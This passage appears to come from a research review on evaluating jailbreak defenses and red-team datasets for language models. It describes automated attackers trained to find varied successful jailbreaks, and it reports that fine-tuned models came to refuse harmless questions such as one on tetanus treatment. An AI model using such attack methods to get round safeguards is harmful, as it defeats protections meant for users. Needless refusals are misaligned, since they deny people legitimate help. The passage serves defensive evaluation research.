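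The developer has to repeat much of this work whenever the underlying model changes. Shi and colleagues found that results for defenses on Gemini 1.5 were often the opposite of those on Gemini 2.0, and concluded that each new version needs a fresh evaluation. A company that releases a model every few months may therefore spend much more on testing a defense than on training it.

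## How the choice of defense changes what an evaluation concludes

Researchers use red-team data to compare defenses or to compare datasets, and the two kinds of experiment are easy to confuse. Most of the results so far come from the first kind, which tests several defenses with the same attacks. A researcher who has built a new red-teaming tool may instead want to compare its attacks with an older tool's. The usual way is to fine-tune one copy of a model on each tool's attacks, then see which copy is harder to attack.

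When researchers score red-team data by how much it helps a defense, the score also depends on which defense they use. Demonstrations, retrieval and fine-tuning benefit from different features of a dataset, so the same dataset can look valuable with one of them and nearly useless with another.

### An illustration with two datasets

Suppose customers use ten tricks on the bookshop's assistant, all equally often. Dataset A contains 1,000 versions of the make-believe trick, and Dataset B contains one example of each trick. Each attack comes with a corrected answer. The percentages in this table are invented.

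| Defense | Effect of A | Effect of B | All attacks stopped with A | All attacks stopped with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five fixed demonstrations | Stops 60% of one trick | Stops 40% of five tricks | 6% | 20% |
| Retrieval of the closest examples | Stops 70% of one trick | Stops 50% of all ten | 7% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning, one pass over the data | Stops 95% of one trick | Stops 5% of all ten | 9.5% | 5% |

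The fixed prompt holds only five of A's 1,000 examples, and those five all teach the same thing. Retrieval can find the right example in B for every trick. Fine-tuning can use all 1,000 examples in A, but one pass over B's ten examples hardly changes the weights. B is therefore the better dataset for the fixed prompt and for retrieval, and A is better for fine-tuning.

Small changes to the setup can reverse the ranking again. If the developer wrote 100 variants of each attack in B before fine-tuning, B would probably do better than A with fine-tuning too. Peng and colleagues found that such variants helped a fine-tuned guard far more than reminders in the prompt. The ranking also depends on the mix of attacks. If half of all attacks used make-believe, five fixed demonstrations from A would stop 30% of attacks, and five from B would stop at most 29%.

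### Active Attacks

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed recent test of this kind. Its method is designed to stop an automated attacker from exploiting one weakness over and over.

The attacker is a small language model that writes short requests. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, scores the target model's answers, and the attacker learns to write requests in proportion to

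p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where p₀(x) is the probability that the original attacker would write request x, r(x) is the probability that the answer is harmful according to the classifier, and β is 0.1. This way of training, called a GFlowNet, should produce a variety of successful attacks instead of only the single best one. In practice it still tends to settle on a few easy kinds.

After every 1,000 training steps, Active Attacks also fine-tunes the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then returns the attacker to its starting state. If the fine-tuning lowers r(x) for a request from 0.9 to 0.1, that request's weight falls by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, so the attacker has to search for different requests. The fine-tuning and reset added about 6% to the training time.

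Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 attacks from each method, had the target model write refusals to them, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the target on each collection. They then tested every copy against every method's attacks. The table shows attack success rates averaged over four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Data used for fine-tuning | GFlowNet's attacks | Active Attacks' attacks |
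|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for novelty | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| GFlowNet | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.2% | 0.4% |

GFlowNet's attacks succeeded more often on the original models, so a tester who ranked the methods by attack success would choose GFlowNet. But models defended with its data were still vulnerable to more than a quarter of the other method's attacks.

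Yun and colleagues emphasize the result for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they describe as a more than 400-fold improvement. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on GFlowNet's data, while GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks' data. But 0.07% is only about two successes in 3,000 attempts, so one more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly. The 31.28% is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points across three runs. The difference had the same direction on all four models, which is better evidence than the size of the ratio on one.

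More seriously, the comparison doesn't measure over-refusal. Some of the "attacks" in the paper's examples are harmless, including a question about how doctors treat tetanus, and the fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse them. Scores on six general tests hardly changed for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but none of them measures how often a model refuses ordinary questions.

### Would the ranking hold with demonstrations?

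Active Attacks has an advantage in this comparison because it uses fine-tuning twice. The attacker looks for requests that still work after fine-tuning, and the researchers judge the data by how much fine-tuning on it improves a model. This data may be less useful to a developer who can only edit the prompt.

To find out, researchers would first need to repeat the final comparison with demonstrations. They would take the same collections of attacks and refusals, choose five examples from each by the same rule, and put them in the original model's prompt. They would then test each version against every method's attacks, and repeat the test with retrieved examples. They would also need to draw the five examples at random several times, since one lucky draw could decide the ranking.

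Researchers would also need to rerun the red teaming. After every 1,000 steps, they would add the new attacks and refusals to the target model's prompt or example store instead of fine-tuning the model. The attacker would then look for requests that get past the demonstrations. If Active Attacks' data did better only in this version, its advantage would come from matching the red teaming to the defense.

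The ranking could also disappear, because these attacks are mostly plain requests and a few example refusals in the prompt might make a small model refuse nearly all of them, whichever collection they came from. The test would therefore need harmless requests too.

Even with fine-tuning, the ranking of the datasets other than Active Attacks' depended on the model. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned nine models on attacks they had collected against another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. On Qwen2.5-7B, GFlowNet's data gave the worst protection of the six datasets. The model resisted 64.7% of attacks, compared with 72.0% after fine-tuning on attacks written by a model that had been shown five examples. On Llama 3.1 8B, GFlowNet's data gave the best protection, at 99.7%, compared with 64.5% for the attacks written from five examples. The difference between these two datasets was small compared with the variation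 between runs on Qwen, but not on Llama. Active Attacks' data gave at least 97% on all nine models.

### Successful attacks and useful data

In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) used a similar test and found a clearer case of a method that attacked well but produced poor training data. Against the original Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rainbow Teaming, the grid search described earlier, succeeded 66.1% of the time, while Jailbreak-R1, an attacker that reasons before it writes, succeeded only 7.4% of the time. But when the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each method's attacks, Jailbreak-R1's data gave better protection. Their own attacker, also called Stable-GFlowNet, succeeded 56.3% of the time against the copy trained on Jailbreak-R1's data and 83.2% against the copy trained on Rainbow Teaming's.

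One possible reason is variety, since Jailbreak-R1's successful attacks formed about 75 distinct groups, compared with 33 for Rainbow Teaming. But ordinary GFlowNet data had only about 18 groups and protected the model better than either. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks on that model succeeded 22.5% of the time. The two GFlowNet methods are closely related, so the training attacks may have resembled the test attacks. Against Jailbreak-R1's attacks, the model trained on Jailbreak-R1's data did better. So the choice of test attacker, like the choice of defense, can favor one dataset over another.

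An attacker can also become more successful while its attacks become less varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together for 12 rounds, rewarding the attacker only for success. In three runs, the attacker's success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, but the average distance between its attacks on the same topic fell to 61–63% of its starting value. Tava didn't test whether the less varied data produced a worse defense.

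The attacks became less varied even though the defender kept learning to refuse them, so updating the target may not be enough to keep an attacker exploring. Active Attacks also resets the attacker and trains it to seek variety, and these steps may matter more than updating the target. This is a guess, because the two studies used different models and attacks.

Diao et al. also report that training on AutoRed's attacks makes models safer. Yun et al. and Kwon et al. likewise measured the benefit of their data only through fine-tuning. Their rankings are useful to a developer who plans to fine-tune a similar model, but they are weak evidence about which attacks to put in a prompt.

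### Which cost to hold equal

Which defense looks best can also depend on how much helpfulness the tester will give up. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defenses that don't require training the model. Refusal demonstrations reduced attack success by 12.1% on average and lowered a score for answer quality by 1.5%. Self-Reminder, the written safety instruction, reduced attack success by 18.1% but lowered quality by 6.7%. Between these two, a developer who would accept a 2% loss in quality would choose the demonstrations, and one who would accept 7% might choose Self-Reminder. Prompt Guard, Meta's small classifier, was better than both, reducing attack success by 54.0% and quality by 0.8%.

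Applying Self-Reminder and then demonstrations reduced attack success by 21.9%. Applying them in the reverse order reduced it by 30.5% but lowered quality more.

How helpfulness is measured can also change which defense looks better. On GPT-5.4-mini, Luo and Han compared a pair of input guards with a larger combination of guards and a safety instruction. The pair lowered the quality score by 6.3%, while the larger combination raised it by 1.4%. But on XSTest's harmless prompts that look dangerous, the pair rejected 1.2% and the larger combination rejected 7.6%. Researchers who report that two defenses have "equal helpfulness" should therefore name the requests they used to measure it.

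### Errors by the judge

An automated judge can make equally safe systems look different. If α is the true attack success rate, t the share of real successes the judge recognizes and f the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, the expected reported rate is

tα + f(1 − α)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates still differ, at 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

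False positives matter most when a defense works well. If a judge recognizes 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones, defenses with true attack success rates of 1% and 4% would have reported rates of about 5.9% and 8.4%. The fourfold difference between the defenses would shrink to less than 1.5-fold in the reported rates.

Defenses can also change the judge's error rate, since they change how the model writes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier built for the purpose recognized 97.4% of the harmful answers, while three general chat models recognized between 6% and 65%. Adding a one-sentence refusal to the start of harmful answers changed the chat models' verdicts 39% to 88% of the time. Refusal demonstrations teach a model to open with such sentences, so chat-model judges, like the phrase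 search described earlier, may overrate this defense.

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) compared two popular judges on more than 5 million answers. The difference between the judges' attack success rates varied by up to 24% across four models all built from Mistral 7B. Using one judge throughout therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, even between versions of the same model.

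*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges did little better than chance when checked against 6,642 human labels. That result probably overstates the problem for ordinary tests, because the researchers labeled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. Even so, correcting for false positives changed which attack looked best. In one comparison, an attack that tries many random variations fell from the highest success rate to the lowest. The study didn't test how defenses affect the judges.

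### Small samples and unequal attempts

If a defense stops all 100 attacks in a test, its true attack success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of no successes in 100 independent attempts is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or roughly 5%. Two defenses could therefore easily be equally good even if one stops every attack in the test and the other lets two through.

Samples of ordinary size also leave a lot of uncertainty when the success rate is near 50%. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 attempts give a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. Testing more attacks won't remove the variation between training runs or between draws of demonstrations, so the tester also has to repeat the training and redraw the demonstrations.

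Small details of the setup can matter as much as a defense. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable settings, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Removing the system message lowered the rate from 77% to 47%. A researcher who added demonstrations and also changed the system message might credit the demonstrations with a drop that the system message caused.

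The number of attempts has an even larger effect. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each, using a setting that makes the answers more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods succeeded on 88%, although that study used a different judge. If one defense is tested with a single attempt per request and another with 50, comparing the attack success rates does little to show which is safer.

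### Attacks that suit one defense

R2D2, the model trained against GCG, resisted AutoDAN better than it resisted PAIR. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' objectives. GCG and AutoDAN are both designed to make the model begin with a particular agreeable sentence, which R2D2 had learned to avoid, while PAIR relies much less on that sentence. A test containing only GCG and AutoDAN would have made R2D2 look like a general defense.

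Testing one defense with attacks developed against another can also be unfair. If a tester searches for attacks on the fine-tuned bookshop assistant and replays them on the version with demonstrations, only the fine-tuned version faces an adaptive attacker. The version with demonstrations would then seem harder to break even if the two were equally easy to break.

Luo and Han avoided favoring any defense by choosing attacks that worked on undefended models, and gave attacks of the same type the same number of queries. They acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at specific defenses. The results on Gemini and the later adaptive tests show how much missing such attacks can matter.

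### A controlled comparison

A fair comparison of the defenses would use one model and one set of records. Each record would contain an attack, the bad answer, a corrected answer, and a similar harmless request with a helpful answer. The tester would keep the system prompt and other settings the same and build four defenses from these records: fixed demonstrations, retrieved demonstrations, a fine-tuned model and a fine-tuned guard. An undefended copy of the model would be the baseline.

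Some differences are inherent to the methods and should remain, such as fine-tuning being able to use every record when a prompt can't. But every defense should have access to the same data and get the same amount of tuning from its developer. If one defense gets 1,000 generated variants, the others should be able to use them too.

The tester would then adjust all the defenses to refuse the same share of ordinary requests, perhaps one percentage point more than the undefended model. This is easy for a guard because it has a threshold to adjust. For demonstrations, the tester could change the number of harmless examples, and for fine-tuning, they could change the share of harmless training data. If a defense can't reach the chosen rate, the tester should report its results at several refusal rates instead.

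Each defense would face the same unseen static attacks, including some kinds missing from the red-team records. A separate adaptive attacker would then attack each one, with the same starting knowledge, number of queries and amount of compute. The tester would count repeated attempts the same way for each defense, and people would check a sample of every system's answers, including some that the judge marked as safe.

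Repeating the experiment with a second dataset would show whether the value of the data depends on the defense. For route d and dataset D, let the benefit be

G(d, D) = ASR without a defense − ASR with route d and dataset D

If G(d, A) − G(d, B) is positive for fine-tuning and negative for demonstrations, the ranking of A and B has reversed, as in the bookshop illustration.

This experiment would be large but possible. Four defenses, two datasets and five repeats make 40 defended systems. Distinguishing a 5% attack success rate from a 10% one with 80% power takes about 435 independent attack scenarios per system. With up to 100 queries per scenario, the adaptive attacks would need at most 1.74 million queries, about three times as many as Shi and colleagues used to test eight defenses on Gemini.
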